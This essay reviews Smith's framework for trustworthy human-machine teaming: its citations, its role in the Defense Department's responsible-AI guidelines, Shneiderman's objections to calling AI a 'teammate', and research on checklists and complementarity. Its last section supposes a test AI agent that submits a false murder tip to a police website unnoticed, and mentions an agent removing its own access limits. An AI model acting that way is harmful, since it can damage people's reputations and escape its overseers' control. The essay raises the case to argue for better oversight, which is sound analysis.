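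In April 2025 Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues published a guidebook for the center on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It emphasizes both "system trustworthiness and operator trust", according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). Smith isn't among the four authors, and the subject makes it harder to apply her rule that a person is always responsible for final decisions about life, because once someone activates such a weapon, it can select and attack a target without further human action. The operator's last real decision may be whether to activate it, so their trust has to be calibrated before then, for conditions they may not be able to see.

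## How the paper was received and what evidence bears on its advice

### Citations, talks and training

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on human-machine teams, credits Smith with insights into building ethical AI teams. It also lists her paper among several that lack "comprehensive, empirically validated strategies" for applying ethical principles, and calls for validation through simulations and metrics. The criticism is fair, since her framework rests on reviews of ethical codes and good practice. But the survey discusses her paper in a section on empirical studies, which is odd because her abstract mentions no experiment.

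The survey is a less reliable guide to what Smith proposed. Chen and colleagues write that her framework makes AI understandable "through advanced natural language processing", the technology that lets computers handle ordinary language. Smith doesn't mention natural language processing in her abstract. She names usability testing there as the method for finding out whether people understand a system, and it works equally well on a system that displays only numbers.

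They also cite Smith when they say that diversity helps humans and machines perform well together, but her argument was about diversity among the people who build the system. A varied group of developers may be more likely to foresee that an ex-partner could misuse a smart thermostat, but that isn't evidence that a varied group of soldiers will work better with a robot.

*Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Tactical Autonomy*, a 2022 review of military systems that need little human involvement, describes Smith's framework in one sentence and doesn't apply it. Another sentence follows her abstract closely but makes good teaming depend on "the level of user confidence" that a system will behave as expected. Smith's phrase, that users "can trust" it, is ambiguous. The review's wording favors the weaker reading, that users feel able to rely on the system.

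Neither work reports what happened when a development team used the framework. The 2022 paper on hazard analysis comes a little closer to practice because it cites Smith, but only on one step of her advice, starting from an existing framework.

Smith presented the framework to practitioners herself. At the RSA Conference in 2020, she described it to security professionals as a "user experience (UX) framework", with the same six qualities as in her abstract. She spoke about related work at AI World Government in 2022, and the following year she taught a workshop in which designers practiced speculating about misuse and abuse. Rosenfeld Media's *Operationalizing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, a reading list for a conference presentation, includes "Designing Trustworthy AI for Human-Machine Teaming", a post she wrote for her institute's blog. So people in several professions wanted to hear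 about the framework, but their attendance doesn't show how many of them used it afterwards.

### From the institute to the Defense Department

Smith's ideas lasted at her own institute, which published a white paper called *Human-Centered AI* in June 2021. In slides on responsible AI for defense, Robinson and Hanna (2023) credit the white paper with the advice that AI systems should be accountable to humans, "identify and explain risks" and be "respectful, honest, and usable". These closely match Smith's themes, though "identify and explain" is a weaker requirement than her "de-risked". But Smith contributed to the white paper, so the resemblance is not evidence that anyone outside her circle had adopted the framework.

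Smith also worked outside her institute with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. In March 2020, the DIU set out to build the Defense Department's ethical principles into its prototype and purchasing programs, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. It published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. Vergun reports in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that the unit had by then spent 18 months working with researchers at Smith's institute, consulting others and testing the guidelines.

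The Software Engineering Institute (2022) says that Smith and her colleague Alexandrea Van Deusen helped develop the guidelines. Smith and four co-authors wrote the unit's 2021 report on what it had learned from them. She and Jared Dunnmon, a technical director at the unit, also explained the guidelines to business readers in the trade publication Emerj.

The framework's part in the guidelines is unclear. The guidelines put the Department's own principles into practice, with workbooks for planning, development and deployment, and Vergun's article mentions neither Smith nor her framework. The guidelines and the framework both ask teams to raise difficult questions early, but so do many other approaches.

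The framework's influence appears more clearly in *Responsible AI*, a set of slides by Van Deusen, Dzombak and Smith (2021) explaining the Department's principles. The presenters also tell their audience to "empower diverse teams in inclusive environments" and to encourage speculation. Both pieces of advice are central to Smith's framework, but neither is among the five principles.

There is also some evidence about the complaint that this kind of work slows projects. John Stockton, a co-founder of the software company Quantifind, gave the unit feedback on the guidelines during a prototype project. He told Vergun that they might speed up adoption because they help a company find "potentially show-stopping issues" in advance. Smith had made a similar argument about early design decisions. However, Stockton's company was working with the unit, and he had little reason to criticize its guidelines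 in a government news story.

### Human control and the word "teammate"

Four months after Smith posted her paper, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that designers should aim for high levels of both automation and human control, although they often assume that more automation must mean less control. The gate system could work this way if the camera read every license plate and checked it against the list, while the guard could see the result, question it and decide whether to raise the barrier.

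Shneiderman also allows for situations that need full human control or full computer control. A car's airbag, for example, has to inflate before the driver could approve it. Smith's rule that humans are always responsible for decisions about life fits the airbag only if "humans" means the engineers who decided years earlier when it should inflate. That is a reasonable reading, but Shneiderman's account covers the case more directly. Smith's is more useful for the earlier problem of how a team discovers that it has such a case.

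Shneiderman also seems to have had difficulty with the vocabulary of trust. His first draft, dated 10 February 2020, had the subtitle "Trusted, Reliable & Safe". By 23 February he had changed it to "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy". The change is small but worthwhile, because people can trust something that isn't trustworthy, such as a broken fuel gauge.

The two disagree more openly about teams. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, called pictures of a human shaking a robot's hand "archaic and misguided". He wanted people to picture themselves working with one another, in charge of the technology. The word "teammate" would understandably bother him, because we give colleagues the benefit of the doubt and share the blame with them when something goes wrong, and we shouldn't do either with a machine.

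Defenders of the word reply that it need not imply all this. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* defines teaming as humans and AI working interdependently toward shared objectives, and denies that this implies "human-like agency". On this view, thinking of the AI as a teammate makes it more urgent to settle who has authority over what. Tsamados (2024) likewise treats teaming as one of two ways human operators can control AI during use, so teaming and control need not be opposites.

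The metaphor also usefully directs attention to whether the human and the AI share an understanding of what each is good at. An effective team needs that understanding, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration with AI. The guard at the gate lacked it until someone told her about the night problem.

But researchers aren't always so careful with the word. The same review describes the AI as a "team member with agency". Chen and colleagues define accountability in a human-machine team as "shared responsibility between humans and AI", which contradicts Smith's view that an AI system has no responsibilities. They even discuss experiments on whether an AI that has behaved unethically can win back people's trust by apologizing. (It couldn't.)

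So Shneiderman was right to worry about the effects of the teammate metaphor, even though Smith keeps responsibility with people. A development team could follow all her advice without calling the machine a teammate, and that is probably safer.

### What checklists can do

Smith's advice depends heavily on a checklist, and checklists have a mixed record. ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist* notes that people have misused or ignored them even in aviation, medicine and structural engineering.

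That article describes *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, a 2020 study in which Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners over several rounds to design a fairness checklist and learn what they wanted from one. They found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals already pressing for fairness, and that much would depend on the organization's culture.

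This supports one of Smith's better arguments, that an agreed document gives a junior programmer permission to object. It also suggests that in a company where managers punish delay, the same programmer may tick the box without objecting. The study is about what practitioners needed and expected from a checklist, so it doesn't show whether using one makes a product fairer.

A team that adopts Smith's checklist could still borrow the researchers' method by having the people who will answer the questions rewrite them for their own product before the project starts. For example, "Can a person override the system?" would become "Can the roommate stop SmartPackage from refusing her parcel?", which is much harder to answer with an automatic yes.

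Smith complained in 2019 that there were few frameworks. Five years later, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, described a "plethora" of them. They surveyed and interviewed practitioners about what tools, knowledge or guidelines they would like for applying the principles of trustworthy AI. This was a sensible question, because by then practitioners were unlikely to need another list of principles. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023) describes the usual approach as a set of principles that, "if considered, should generate better AI", so a great deal depends on whether developers consider them.

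Regulation might make teams more likely to consider them. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) presents a method for writing guidelines that are based on regulations and usable by staff in technical and non-technical roles. A manager can postpone a voluntary exercise more easily than a legal duty, and Smith expected that many businesses would need lawsuits to persuade them. Yet regulators mostly write rules for harms they already know about. A team that invents a *Black Mirror* episode about its product may find a harm that no rule covers, so spending an afternoon on the exercises would still be worthwhile.

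### When people and AI do better together

Even a team that does all this well may build a system that makes its user's decisions worse. Researchers call it "complementarity" when humans and AI together do better than either could alone. The guard at the gate achieved it when she followed the AI only by day.

This seems to be uncommon in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Results were also worse when people were making decisions than when they were creating something.

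One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI's advice is wrong. If so, a human check becomes less useful as AI improves, unless the person knows something the AI doesn't. This is a problem for Smith because she most wants people to control significant decisions, and the results were worse for decisions. Her argument from responsibility still holds, but an agency shouldn't assume that a human reviewer will also make its decisions more accurate.

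The experiments that Chen and colleagues survey mostly compare human-AI teams with all-human ones, and the results vary with the task. In a simulated emergency response, teams that included AI were more aware of the situation, while all-human teams had a better shared understanding. In simulated drone missions, all-human teams were more efficient because they coordinated better, and the AI teammates struggled to communicate. AI systems now handle language far better than those teammates did, so the drone result may not hold today.

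Several of these experiments bear on Smith's advice about openness. In one group of simulations, telling operators about the system's status, reasoning and plans improved their performance and their trust, but under some conditions it also gave them more work and slowed their decisions. In a simulated search and rescue, explanations given on request helped people follow the situation about as well as frequent explanations did. Teams therefore have reason to be cautious about Smith's instruction to "overcommunicate", at least while someone is busy with the task.

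In one experiment, teams of three humans and an AI flew a simulated aircraft after different kinds of training. Teams that had practiced coordination communicated better and trusted more, but they didn't outperform teams that had learned only the basic skills. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest performance benefit. Still, the result fits Smith's later decision to make calibrated trust the goal.

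Too little trust can be just as wasteful. Chen and colleagues describe a survey of 20 medical professionals who used a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system was effective, but the professionals were largely indifferent to it because they didn't understand how it worked and had little trust in it. The sample is small, but they were using a real system in a hospital, whereas most of the research takes place in simulations.

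*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of a decade of such research, concludes that good teaming depends partly on whether the interaction helps people form accurate expectations, calibrate their trust and manage responsibility. This conclusion supports Smith's focus, but it doesn't establish that her checklist and exercises produce such interactions.

### AI agents

Smith wrote her framework before AI agents were in common use. These agents carry out tasks in many steps without a person approving each one. Applying the framework to them extends her work, and she might do it differently.

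Suppose a company is testing an agent with internet access. The agent submits a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a police website. Nobody at the company notices for two months, and the police learn only then where the tip came from.

Smith's questions about who can report a problem and whom the team must notify are more relevant here than her demand that a person be able to override the system. An override would not help, because people can't override an action they haven't noticed. The company could cut off the agent's internet access as soon as it knew, so the weak points are finding out and telling the police.

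Her rule that a system must identify itself as AI would also be useful if it covered everyone an agent deals with, not only its users. If an agent had to name itself and its operator on every form it submitted, a police department that received one could contact the company the same day.

Her rules for significant decisions are harder to apply to an agent with access to the whole internet. The developers of SmartPackage can list the decisions their product makes and mark the refusal of a parcel as significant. An internet agent can make decisions that nobody thought to list, such as submitting a tip about a murder, which could seriously damage somebody's reputation. Its developers would do better to limit which sites it can reach and which forms it can submit, so that it can't make most significant decisions. They would also have to make sure that the agent can't remove those limits.
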